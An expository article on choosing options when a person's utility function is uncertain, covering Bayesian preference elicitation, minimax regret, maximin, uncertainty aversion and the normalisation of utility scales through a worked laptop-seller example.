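# Choosing what to offer when a person's utility function is unknown

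## Utility functions, beliefs about them, and a running example

Decision theory usually assumes that a person knows what she wants, is unsure what will happen, and picks the action with the best prospects. Choice under utility uncertainty treats her preferences as uncertain too. A shop assistant recommending a laptop to a stranger faces this problem, as does a doctor advising a patient about a test the patient has never considered. People also face it themselves when they choose among things they have not tried. The Bayesian approach assigns a probability to each set of preferences the person might have, chooses by averaging over them, and revises the probabilities when the person answers a question or makes a choice. Statisticians and economists have studied the subject under the name adaptive utility. Computer scientists call it preference elicitation and have applied it to recommender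 systems and decision aids.

### Utility and expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Bentham and Mill used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness, but most decision theorists now use it as a measure of preference. These preferences need not be selfish. Someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on a lavish dinner assigns higher utility to the gift.

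When an action could lead to several outcomes, its expected utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by probability:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × u(o)

Here P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the person takes action A, u(o) is the utility of that outcome, and the sum is over all outcomes. Under expected utility theory, the person should choose the action with the highest sum.

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, she stays dry but has to carry it (utility 5). Without it, she gets wet if it rains (utility 0) and walks dry and unburdened if it does not (utility 10). Taking the umbrella therefore has expected utility 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the three utilities were 4, 2 and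 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10, the outcomes would keep their order, but taking the umbrella would have expected utility 4 and leaving it would have 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it.

The right choice therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their ranking. *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008) describes a way to measure these gaps, called the standard gamble. The best outcome is assigned utility 1 and the worst utility 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. In the first version of the umbrella problem, carrying the umbrella lies halfway between the worst outcome and the best, so p is 1/2. Leaving it at home is a gamble with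 only a 0.4 chance of the best outcome, so she should carry it. In the second version, carrying it lies a third of the way up, so p is 1/3 and she should take the gamble.

Adding the same constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes none of these decisions, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change which of two days is warmer. This freedom is harmless when there is only one utility function, but it causes trouble when someone wants to average over several.

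### Being unsure what someone wants

Suppose a friend packs the walker's bag for her. He accepts the 0.6 chance of rain but does not know which of the two utility functions is hers. A better forecast could reduce his uncertainty about the rain, and a conversation with the walker could reduce his uncertainty about her preferences. If the chance of dry weather were above 1/2, both utility functions would favour leaving the umbrella, and if it were below 1/3, both would favour taking it. In either case, he would not need to ask her. But the chance is 0.4, between those values, so what he should pack depends on which utility function is hers.

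People can be unsure of their own preferences in the same way. Houlding's example is a shopper choosing between an apple and a banana who has eaten many apples but never a banana. She can look at the banana, smell it and ask her friends about it, but she cannot taste it before she buys. Houlding also points to test drives and free samples, which would have little purpose if customers already knew how much they would like the product. These examples also involve uncertainty about facts, since a test drive reveals facts about the car, and one could say that the shopper knows how much she likes every possible flavour but not which flavour a banana has. Calculations can often treat uncertainty about facts and about preferences alike, by averaging over the possibilities weighted by their probabilities. However, as Cyert and DeGroot (1987) point out in *Adaptive Utility*, standard theory lets a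 decision maker change her probabilities, but not her utilities, in light of new information.

A more serious worry is that there may be no settled utility function to be uncertain about. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, assume that each user has a true underlying utility function, but they call the utility-theoretic perspective a "methodological convenience" and acknowledge work in behavioural economics suggesting that people often construct their preferences while deciding. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, cite findings that different ways of eliciting utilities give very different results for the same person, and that the result of a standard gamble depends on the order in which the interviewer tries values of p. Probabilities over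 utility functions can still be useful, but these findings suggest reading them as a forecast of the preferences a person would settle on, which the interviewer's questions may help create.

### A probability distribution over utility functions

A belief over utility functions is a probability distribution over the utility functions the person might have. To keep it manageable, modellers usually fix the general form of the function and leave some numbers in it unknown. Viappiani and Boutilier write u(x; w) for the utility of option x to a person with weights w. For cars, a simple version would be

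u(x; w) = w1 × (fuel economy of x) + w2 × (engine size of x) + w3 × (colour score of x)

and two buyers would differ only in their three weights. A belief over utility functions is then a probability distribution over w. Before the person has answered a question, this distribution is the prior. After an answer it is the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next question.

A prior can come from data about other people. Chajewska and colleagues studied prenatal testing, where the available tests can detect a chromosomal abnormality but raise the risk of miscarriage. The best choice depends heavily on how a woman regards each of these outcomes, so they thought that recommending testing to every woman over 35 would rarely suit all of them. Measuring each patient's utilities in full was also impractical, because the decision had more than 70 possible outcomes and every standard gamble takes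 a series of questions. They proposed treating the patient's utilities as random variables. Medical centres already collected databases of utility functions for cost-benefit studies, and the distribution of utilities estimated from these databases can serve as the prior for a new patient. It can have several peaks, one for each cluster of patients with similar attitudes. Where nobody has collected such data, a prior can be hard to obtain, which Viappiani and Boutilier count among the main drawbacks of the Bayesian approach.

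In the 1960s Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, and then Ronald Howard, developed the theory of the value of information, which measures how much a decision maker gains by learning something before acting. In the 1970s Cyert and DeGroot applied Bayesian learning to preferences and introduced the term adaptive utility, though according to Houlding the idea received little attention for decades afterward. Computer scientists began working on the problem of unknown utilities in 2000, when Chajewska and colleagues used Howard's measure to select questions about a patient's utilities. *Optimal Recommendation Sets* (Price and Messinger, 2005) examined how to choose several options to show together, and Viappiani and Boutilier later connected that problem with how to choose questions.

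### Four laptops and two kinds of buyer

Price and Messinger devised a small laptop problem that Viappiani and Boutilier retell with two kinds of buyer. A seller has four laptops, each with a score for battery life and a score for processor speed. Utility is a weighted sum of the two:

u(x; w) = w1 × (battery life of x) + w2 × (speed of x)

The buyer is either a video editor or a traveller. The editor cares only about speed and has weights (0, 1), while the traveller cares only about battery life and has weights (1, 0). The seller cannot tell which type the buyer is and gives each a prior probability of 1/2. Laptop x2 scores 0.5 on battery life and 0.6 on speed, so its utility to the editor is 0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.6.

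| Laptop | Battery life | Speed | Utility to a video editor | Utility to a traveller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| x3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| x4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |

Each type puts all its weight on one feature, so a laptop's utility to that type is its score on that feature. The editor ranks the laptops x1, x2, x3, x4, and the traveller ranks them in reverse order. Laptops x1 and x4 are each ideal for one type and nearly worthless to the other, while x2 and x3 are tolerable for both. The seller knows what each laptop can do and is uncertain only about the buyer.

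Real buyers are less extreme, and Viappiani and Boutilier also try a third, balanced type with weights 0.52 on battery life and 0.48 on speed. For this buyer x3 is best, with utility 0.52 × 0.6 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.552, compared with 0.548 for x2, 0.544 for x4 and 0.506 for x1. Adding this type changes some of the answers, but the running example uses only two types so that every calculation fits on one line.

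### Revising the belief after an answer

Suppose the seller asks whether the buyer would rather have x1 or x4, and she says x1. To learn from her answer, he needs a response model, which is an assumption about how probable each answer is for a person with a given utility function. In the simplest response model, the buyer always names the option she prefers, so her answer proves that she is an editor. But people misread questions and click the wrong button, so suppose instead that a buyer of either type names the wrong laptop one time in ten. An editor then says "x1" with probability 0.9, and a traveller with probability 0.1.

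Bayes' rule combines these figures with the prior:

P(w | answer) = P(answer | w) × P(w) / P(answer)

The numerator is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the editor and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the traveller. The denominator is their sum, 0.5, which is the overall probability of hearing "x1". The posterior probability that the buyer is an editor is therefore 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9.

This posterior equals the reliability of the answer only because the prior is even. If four out of five of the shop's customers were travellers, the two numerators would be 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the posterior probability that the customer is an editor would be 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69.

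The seller updates on further answers in the same way. Suppose she starts again from even odds, hears "x1" as the first answer, and then asks about x2 and x3. If the buyer names x2, the faster of the two, the probability that the buyer is an editor rises to 0.81 / 0.82, or about 0.99. If the buyer names x3, the two answers cancel and the probability returns to 1/2. This assumes that mistakes on the two questions are independent and equally likely. The second assumption is doubtful because, for both types, the utilities of x2 and x3 differ by only 0.1, compared with 0.95 for x1 and x4, and people may well make more mistakes when they care less about the difference.

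Even a perfectly reliable answer can leave some uncertainty. If a buyer is equally likely to be an editor, a traveller or a balanced buyer, and she truthfully says she prefers x4 to x1, she cannot be an editor, and the other two types each have probability 1/2. When the weights can take any value in a continuous range, the same rule applies with an integral in place of the sum. The posterior then seldom has a convenient formula, so programs usually approximate it, for example with a large random sample of weights.

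The seller has three decisions to make. If he can offer only one laptop, he must choose between the safer options, x2 and x3, and the riskier extremes. If he can show two laptops and let the buyer pick, he must choose a pair, and the best pair may not be the two laptops he would rate highest individually. He must also decide whether to ask a question before offering anything. Asking takes some of the buyer's time and can improve the offer only if her answer might change it.

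## Choosing one option when the utility function is uncertain

A seller who can offer only one laptop, and cannot ask anything first, can treat his uncertainty about the buyer as the walker treated her uncertainty about the rain. He averages each laptop's utility over his belief about the buyer and offers the laptop with the highest average:

EU(x) = Σ P(w) × u(x; w)

Here P(w) is the probability that the buyer has weights w, and the sum is over all the weights she might have. Laptop x1 has expected utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525, and x2 has 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55. By symmetry, x3 has 0.55 and x4 has 0.525. The seller should therefore offer x2 or x3, although neither type of buyer ranks either one first.

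This result depends on the odds being nearly even. If the buyer is an editor with probability p, x1 has expected utility 0.05 + 0.95p and x2 has 0.5 + 0.1p, so x1 is better whenever p is above 9/17, or about 0.53. Likewise, x4 is best whenever p is below 8/17, or about 0.47. If a buyer picks x1 over x4 and p rises to 0.9, x1 has expected utility 0.905 and x2 only 0.59.

Some options have uncertain outcomes. A refurbished laptop might arrive faulty, for example, so the seller has to average over the possible outcomes as well as the buyer's possible preferences. Boutilier (2003) calls the result "expected expected utility" and warns that it is sensitive to how one writes each utility function. The laptop example assumes that a utility of 1 means the same for an editor as for a traveller.

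### The most probable buyer and the average buyer

The plug-in choice, which is the best option under the most probable utility function, is simpler to find than the option with the highest expected utility, but it can be much worse. Suppose a customer is of type A with probability 0.6 and type B with probability 0.4, and a seller can offer P or Q. Type A rates P at 1 and Q at 0.9, while type B rates P at 0 and Q at 0.9. The plug-in choice is P, because the more probable type prefers it. But P has expected utility 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and Q has 0.9. Choosing P over Q gains 0.1 if the customer is of type A and loses 0.9 if the customer is of type B, so P is the better choice only if the probability of type A is above 0.9.

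According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an adequate decision rule should weigh every possible outcome of an act by its probability, rather than consider only the best, the worst or the most likely. The plug-in choice does not do this, because it is the same whether type A has probability 0.51 or 0.99. With a hundred possible types, the most probable one might have a probability of only 0.02. The plug-in choice does no harm when the same option is best under every plausible utility function.

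Averaging the weights is a better shortcut. When utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, as it is for the laptops, the average of the utilities equals the utility at the average weights:

Σ P(w) × u(x; w) = (mean of w1) × (battery life of x) + (mean of w2) × (speed of x)

The seller can therefore choose the best laptop for an average buyer with weights (0.5, 0.5). This buyer's utility for x1 is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.525, as before. The choice is right even though no customer in the example has these weights. With a random sample of 10,000 possible buyers, this method also saves work, because the seller averages the weights once and then scores each laptop once instead of 10,000 times.

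Averaging over the possible utility functions works for gambles too. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier treat the utilities of all the possible outcomes as a list of unknown numbers and note that expected utility is linear in that list. A doctor who knows how likely each outcome is under each prenatal test can therefore choose a test for a patient using only her average utility for each outcome.

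The shortcut can fail when utility is not linear in the weights. One alternative that Viappiani and Boutilier list is multiplicative utility, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. For the editor and the traveller this gives the same utilities as before, since each has one weight of 1 and one of 0. Suppose the buyer is an editor with probability 0.6. The average utilities are 0.62 for x1 and 0.56 for x2, so the seller should offer x1. The average weights are 0.4 on battery life and 0.6 on speed. At those weights, x1 has utility 0.05^0.4 × 1^0.6, or about 0.30, and x2 has about 0.56, so the shortcut would lead the seller to offer x2.

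Even when utility is linear, the shortcut works only for choosing a single option. If the seller shows x1 and x4 together, an editor takes x1, a traveller takes x4, and each gets a utility of 1. The average buyer would get 0.525 from either, so she would be indifferent between them. Her weights also don't help interpret an answer, because every actual buyer strongly prefers one of the two.

### Why take an average?

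One defence of averaging is that it gives the best results in the long run. If thousands of customers come to the shop and half are editors, offering everyone x2 gives an average utility of 0.55, while offering everyone x1 gives 0.525. But a patient choosing a prenatal test may face that decision only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that long-run arguments for expected utility have become less popular, and many defenders of expected utility argue from axioms about preference instead.

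We can apply those axioms here by treating the unknown utility function as part of the unknown state of the world. The friend packing the walker's bag would usually distinguish two states, rain and no rain. If each state also specifies which of the two utility functions the walker has, there are four states, and he can apply ordinary decision theory to them.

The standard gamble shows why this leads to an average. Giving x2 to an editor is as good as a gamble with a 0.6 chance of the best outcome and a 0.4 chance of the worst. Giving it to a traveller is as good as a gamble with a 0.5 chance of each. The seller does not know which buyer he has, so offering x2 is as good as tossing a coin to decide which of these gambles to play. The overall chance of the best outcome is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55, compared with 0.525 for x1. Since both offers are equivalent to gambles between the same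 two outcomes, x2 is the better offer because it has the higher chance of the best one.

Cyert and DeGroot represented the unknown part of the utility function by a parameter, θ, but according to Houlding they did not define θ precisely or give axioms for choosing when it is unknown. He calls θ the person's state of mind, and each value represents one complete ranking of the options. Her state of mind determines how much she values what she gets, which depends on the state of nature. She cannot choose her state of mind, just as she cannot decide to prefer bananas to apples.

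A person's tastes may be correlated with the outcomes of their options. In one of Houlding's examples, a customer can visit a shop that always sells chocolate cake or one that sells either carrot or sponge cake, depending on the day. The second shop's owner may be good at guessing which cake that day's customers will like. Suppose the customer is equally likely to prefer carrot or sponge, with utility 1 for the one she prefers, 0 for the other and 0.6 for chocolate. If the owner picks at random, the second shop has expected utility 0.5, so she should choose the chocolate cake. If he guesses right 80% of the time, it has expected utility 0.8, so she should choose the second shop. When tastes and outcomes are correlated, expected utility has to be calculated from their joint probabilities.

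Houlding defines the adaptive utility of an option as its utility averaged over θ, and argues that anyone who accepts six standard axioms should choose the option with the highest adaptive utility. The axioms are:

- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
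- The Archimedean axiom: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other gamble between them is worse.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A.
- Monotonicity: improving what an option yields in one state, and changing nothing else, does not make the option worse.
- Reversal: when a prize depends on both a horse race and a roulette wheel, it does not matter which happens first.

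Houlding first applies the theory to get a utility function for each state of mind. He then treats the resulting utilities as prizes, so that an option becomes a lottery over numbers, and applies the theory again to those lotteries. This gives a way of valuing the numbers that is unique up to the choice of scale. If the utilities are comparable across states of mind, he argues, the value of each number can be the number itself, so a lottery over them is worth their average.

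Much depends on what "comparable" means. Under Houlding's definition, utilities are comparable only if the person would trade them across states of mind at the rates given by the numbers. For example, she would have to be indifferent between an outcome worth 0.6 in one state of mind and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of an outcome worth 1 in another and a 0.4 chance of one worth 0. Someone who dislikes uncertainty about her own tastes might refuse that trade, and the axioms alone would not determine what numbers she should use instead.

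For a single decision, adaptive utility gives the same choice as ordinary theory would if the averaged utility function were the person's true one. The two can differ when she makes a series of decisions, because she can learn what to choose later by trying something now.

### Can people compare different states of mind?

This argument stretches the Completeness axiom more than any other, since preferences must now cover combinations of an outcome and a state of mind. The fruit shopper must be able to say whether she would rather eat an apple as someone who loves bananas or a banana as someone who finds them merely pleasant. Houlding accepts that this is more than ordinary theory requires, and that nobody could ever play the gambles involved. He replies that ordinary Completeness already relies on hypothetical choices, and suggests describing each state of mind in familiar terms, such as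 bananas being as nice as her favourite food. That may work for fruit, but he concedes that it becomes difficult or impossible when there are many possible utility functions.

Some philosophers raise the deeper objection that there may be no fact about which option is better for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person choosing between a military career and the priesthood who prefers neither and is not indifferent either. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher military salary should settle the matter, but it does not. A Bayesian can answer that she does have a preference but has not yet worked out what it is. She can then assign probabilities to the possibilities and average over them, but if she has no preference to work out, there is nothing for those probabilities to be about.

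People who reject Completeness can represent her preferences with a set of utility functions and no probabilities. One rule, E-admissibility, permits any option that is best under at least one function in the set. If the set contains only the editor's and the traveller's utility functions, it permits x1 and x4 and excludes x2 and x3, the two laptops with the highest expected utility. A more permissive rule, maximality, excludes an option only if some other option is better under every function in the set. It permits all four laptops, because the editor and the traveller rank them in opposite orders. The seller would then need some other way to decide which laptop to offer.

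### Choosing without a prior

A new shop has no sales records, and its owner may feel that even odds would be a guess. Minimax regret needs only a list of the utility functions the buyer might have. The regret of an option is how far it falls short of the best option for that buyer:

R(x; w) = max over y of u(y; w) − u(x; w)

The maximum regret of x is the largest value of R(x; w) over all w on the list. The seller chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. The best laptop for each type has utility 1, so the regret of x2 is 0.4 for an editor and 0.5 for a traveller.

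| Laptop | Regret, editor | Regret, traveller | Expected regret | Maximum regret | Minimum utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| x2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x4 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The seller should again offer x2 or x3. Adding buyers with intermediate weights would not change this, because with linear utility a laptop's regret is always greatest at one of the extremes. The table also shows expected regret. As Viappiani and Boutilier point out, minimising expected regret always gives the same choice as maximising expected utility, so maximising expected utility and minimising maximum regret differ only in whether they average the regrets or take the largest.

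In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) explain the rule by imagining an adversary who picks the buyer's utility function from those consistent with what the seller knows. Minimax regret limits the damage the adversary can do. A seller who offers x2 can be sure that no other laptop would have been more than 0.5 better for the buyer, and if that guarantee is too weak, he can ask her a question. He can also easily include simple facts about her preferences. In Viappiani and Boutilier's example, requiring that a car buyer care more about fuel economy than luggage capacity rules out some utility functions, and nobody has to assign probabilities to the rest.

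A Bayesian would object that the rule ignores how likely each type of buyer is. If 95% of customers were editors, x2 or x3 would still minimise maximum regret, but x1 would have expected utility 0.9525 and x2 only 0.595. Supporters of minimax regret can reply that they recommend it for sellers without such figures. But a seller may know enough to choose without exact probabilities. If he is confident that at least 60% of his customers are editors, x1 has the highest expected utility whatever the exact share. Houlding points out more generally that a decision-maker need not settle on one distribution when the same decision is best under all the plausible ones. The case for minimax regret is therefore strongest when the best offer depends on which plausible prior is used.

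Minimax regret can also depend on options that the seller does not offer. Suppose x1 sells out. The best remaining laptop for an editor is x2, so the maximum regret of x3 falls to 0.4. The maximum regret of x2 is still 0.5, so the seller should offer x3. If x4 sells out instead, he should offer x2. In both cases, x2 and x3 are unchanged and their expected utilities remain equal. A supporter of minimax regret could say that the choice should depend on the other options, because what a buyer misses out on depends on what was in the shop.

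Maximin is a simpler rule that also needs no probabilities. The seller chooses the laptop whose lowest possible utility is highest, which again means x2 or x3. *Robust Optimization of Recommendation Sets with the Maximin Utility Criterion* gives an efficient way to find the maximin option even when a product has very many possible configurations. The rule appeals to someone who wants to guarantee the buyer a minimum level of satisfaction.

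Maximin can let the buyer with the least at stake determine the choice. Suppose the list also includes someone who hardly cares about laptops, with weights of 0.04 on battery life and 0.02 on speed. Her utilities for x1 to x4 are 0.022, 0.032, 0.034 and 0.041. These are now the minimum utilities of the four laptops, so maximin selects x4. Compared with x3, x4 raises her utility by 0.007 but would lower an editor's by 0.45. Minimax regret still selects x2 or x3, because her regret is at most 0.019 for any laptop.

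The Hurwicz criterion is less pessimistic. It scores each option by a weighted average of its highest and lowest utilities. If the seller puts a weight of 0.7 on the highest, x1 and x4 both score 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.715, and x2 and x3 score 0.57. But no single belief about the buyer could justify the scores of both x1 and x4, because the seller is in effect assuming that the buyer is an editor with probability 0.7 when scoring x1 and a traveller with probability 0.7 when scoring x4.

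### Aversion to uncertainty about utility

Other critics accept the probabilities but reject Independence. They think a cautious person should give up some expected utility to reduce the uncertainty. Their best-known example is the Allais paradox, which Houlding presents as two choices. Many people prefer £3,000 for certain to a 0.8 chance of £4,000, but prefer a 0.2 chance of £4,000 to a 0.25 chance of £3,000. If £0 has utility 0, the first preference means u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000), and the second means it is less. Each gamble in the second pair is a one-in-four chance of getting the matching option in the first pair, so Independence requires the same preference in both. Maurice Allais concluded that rationality does not require Independence and that people may reasonably care about the spread of possible results as well as the average.

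Cyert and DeGroot blamed such examples on the assumption that utilities are fixed. But uncertainty about utility does not resolve the paradox by itself, because an average of several utility functions is also a utility function and leads to the same contradiction. To resolve it, the person's beliefs about her tastes would have to change between the two choices. Houlding objects that she would then have to learn about her preferences merely from being offered the lotteries, and thinks it more likely that people do not see what their choices imply.

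Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler replaced Independence with an axiom that allows a taste for hedging. Under their axiom, a person who is indifferent between two options likes a gamble between them at least as much as either. This leads to a rule called Γ-maximin, in which she considers a range of probability distributions and chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. If the seller thinks the probability that a customer is an editor is between 0.4 and 0.8, the lowest expected utility is 0.43 for x1 and 0.54 for x2, so he should offer x2. If the range is 0.6 to 0.9, the figures are 0.62 and 0.56, so he should offer x1. Unlike maximin, this rule lets him use rough evidence about his customers.

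Oddly, though, hedging can give the seller a reason to keep tossing a coin. If he has no idea what the probability is, the lowest expected utility of both x2 and x3 is 0.5. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives both an editor and a traveller an expected utility of 0.55, so he should prefer the coin toss. But once the coin has landed, he has either x2 or x3, whose lowest expected utility is still 0.5, so he has the same reason to toss again. An expected utility maximiser is indifferent between x2, x3 and the coin toss, and so has no reason to keep tossing.

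A seller could also be cautious by applying a curved function to the utilities before averaging them, so that low utilities count for more. With square roots, x1 scores 0.61 and x2 scores 0.74 at even odds. He should then switch to x1 only when the probability of an editor is above about 0.68, instead of 0.53. Economists have developed similar models for people who are unsure of the probabilities of events. *Uncertainty Aversion With Second-Order Probabilities and Utilities* (Nau, 2001) describes a decision maker who obeys Independence only among states that are about equally uncertain. *Second order beliefs models of choice under imprecise risk* (Giraud, 2014) compares models with curved functions to models in which the person's beliefs about the probabilities do not add up as ordinary probabilities do.

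In a reply that Houlding reports, Bruno de Finetti objected that utilities already reflect a person's attitude to risk. An editor's utility of 0.6 for x2 comes from a standard gamble, so it already includes her dislike of gambling, and taking its square root would count that dislike twice. However, the odds in a standard gamble are known, and many people treat unknown odds differently. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions, and most people would rather bet on red than on black. Someone who thinks this reasonable could take the same attitude to a stranger's tastes. If the stranger has a 0.6 probability of being an editor, a seller who used square roots would offer x2, even though its expected utility is 0.56 and that of x1 is 0.62.

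## Putting the possible utility functions on one scale

The seller's average treats an editor's utilities and a traveller's as comparable, but nothing in their preferences fixes a common scale. A utility function u represents the same preferences as any function of the form

a × u + b, where a is greater than 0

Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation of u. The shift b does no harm even when the seller averages. Adding 5 to all the traveller's utilities adds 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to the expected utility of every laptop, so the order stays the same. The multiplier a is different. Suppose the seller multiplies the traveller's utilities by ten and leaves the editor's alone:

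| Laptop | Utility to a video editor | Utility to a traveller, times ten | Expected utility at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| x2 | 0.6 | 5 | 2.8 |
| x3 | 0.5 | 6 | 3.25 |
| x4 | 0.05 | 10 | 5.025 |

The traveller still ranks the laptops in the same order and would accept the same gambles, but the best single offer is now x4 instead of x2 or x3. A much smaller factor would also have made x4 best. If k is the number that multiplies the traveller's utilities, x1 is best when k is below about 0.89, x2 between about 0.89 and 1, x3 between 1 and 1.125, and x4 above 1.125. A compromise laptop is therefore no longer the best offer if travellers care more than an eighth more than the seller assumed.

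### Probability and scale combined

Multiplying the traveller's utilities by ten has the same effect on the offer as making travellers ten times as likely relative to editors. Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014), in *Loudness*, a technical note from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked out the general relationship. They were interested in how an AI should act when it is unsure what humanity would want after more thought, but the mathematics applies to any chooser. They subtract each utility function's lowest value and divide by its range, so that it runs from 0 to 1. Averaging the original functions with the original probabilities then leads to the same choices as averaging the normalised functions with these weights:

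L(w) = P(w) × range(w) / Σ P(w′) × range(w′)

L(w) is called the loudness of w. After the rescaling, the traveller's utilities have a range of 9.5 and the editor's have a range of 0.95, so if the two are equally likely, the traveller has loudness 10/11. The seller then behaves exactly like someone who uses the original scale and thinks that ten in eleven buyers are travellers.

He does not believe this, and the difference affects what he should offer once he learns more about the buyer. Suppose she picks x1 over x4 and he becomes 90% sure that she is an editor. On the original scale, he should now offer x1. If the traveller's utilities are multiplied by ten, x1 has expected utility 0.95 and x3 has 1.05, so he should offer x3 even though he is 90% sure that she is an editor.

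The probabilities arguably have a meaning of their own, since the seller can check them against sales records. Fallenstein and Stiennon agree that people have intuitions about probabilities, but doubt that people have similar intuitions about how strong one set of preferences is compared with another. This is most doubtful when the preferences are someone else's. The seller uses a utility function only to describe the buyer's choices, and those choices give no standard for saying that her preferences would be twice as strong if she were a traveller. If the scale is arbitrary, the loudness is arbitrary too, even when the probabilities are based on good sales records.

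Economists face a related difficulty when a person values the same prize differently in different states of the world. *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* explains that the basic axioms then yield only a separate utility function for each state. Each function combines the state's probability with how much the person values prizes in that state, so we can't tell from her choices whether she gives a state great weight because she thinks it likely or because she cares a lot about what happens in it.

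People choose more carefully when more is at stake, but under a common response model, a person's mistakes don't reveal how much she cares. The model makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(α × its utility), where α measures how sensitive the person's choices are to utility. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) includes a proof that multiplying every utility by some number has the same effect on her choices as multiplying α by that number. For example, if a traveller picks x4 over x1 87% of the time, she may have the original utilities and an α of 2, or utilities ten times as large and an α of 0.2. An analyst therefore has to fix the scale of the utilities before estimating α.

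### A shared best and worst outcome

Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, used the axioms of decision theory to work out when averaging over utility functions makes sense. The condition Houlding reports, called extremum equivalence, is that every possible utility function must have the same best and worst outcomes and give them the same two values, such as 1 and 0. Every option is then equivalent to some overall chance of the best outcome, as the standard-gamble argument for averaging requires.

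Someone who is unsure how cautious she is about money can meet this condition. In one of Houlding's examples, rewards run from 0 to 100 and the utility of a reward r is a rescaled version of log(r + θ), where θ may be 10, 20 or 30. Whatever θ is, 100 is best and 0 is worst, so he sets their utilities to 1 and 0. A reward of 50 has utility 0.75, 0.70 or 0.67. If the three values of θ are equally likely, the average is about 0.705, so she should prefer 50 for certain to a 0.7 chance of 100.

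The four laptops do not meet the condition, since the editor's favourite is the traveller's least favourite. But the seller can imagine a perfect laptop that scores 1 on both features and a useless one that scores 0 on both. Each type's weights add up to 1, so every type gives the perfect laptop utility 1 and the useless one utility 0. Using the original numbers therefore means assuming that getting the perfect laptop instead of the useless one matters equally to every buyer.

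If the seller asks a buyer to choose between two real laptops, he learns which one she prefers but not where either falls on the shared scale. He can measure a laptop against the shared endpoints with a standard gamble. For example, he could ask whether she would rather have x2 or a gamble with a 0.55 chance of the perfect laptop and a 0.45 chance of the useless one. An editor would take x2 and a traveller would take the gamble. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) uses questions of this form. If the seller instead used each buyer's own favourite and least favourite laptops as the endpoints, the answers would be on different scales. Even with shared endpoints, the seller cannot tell from the answers whether the endpoints matter equally to everyone, so he has to assume they do before he asks.

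This assumption is easy to overlook because fixing the endpoints is harmless for one person. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) calls it customary. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (2013) looks for clusters of similar patients in a database of utility functions, and assumes the functions are already normalised. When the database supplies a prior for a new patient, normalising the functions also determines how much each cluster counts.

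*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses two ways to normalise the same weights, one that makes them add up to 1 and one that makes their squares add up to 1. Each person's ranking is the same under both, but the average utilities can rank the options differently. Suppose one buyer in ten is an editor and the rest are balanced buyers with weights 0.52 and 0.48. If the weights add up to 1, x1 has a higher average utility than x2, 0.555 to 0.553. If their squares add up to 1, the balanced buyers' utilities are about 1.41 times as large, and x2 has the higher average, 0.757 to 0.744.

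Houlding considers extremum equivalence too strong for many decisions. In his fruit example, a person may prefer apples in one state of mind and bananas in another, so there is no shared best outcome. Even when people share a best outcome, they may care about it to different degrees. For example, the customer who hardly cares about laptops has weights of 0.04 and 0.02. Setting her utility for the perfect laptop to 1 raises these to 0.67 and 0.33. Suppose one buyer in five is an editor and the rest are like her. With the original weights, x1 has an expected utility of 0.218, against 0.043 for x4. After normalisation, x4 has the higher expected utility, 0.557 against 0.493. Choosing x4 gives the editors a laptop that is nearly worthless to them, for the benefit of people who barely notice the difference.

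### Money as a yardstick

The seller could avoid this by measuring preferences against something outside the shop, such as money. In a footnote to his 2002 paper, Boutilier acknowledges that averaging needs "calibration assumptions" and suggests that readers worried about them treat utility as expected monetary value or some other surrogate. The customer who hardly cares about laptops would not pay much more for a better one, so her preferences would have little weight in the average.

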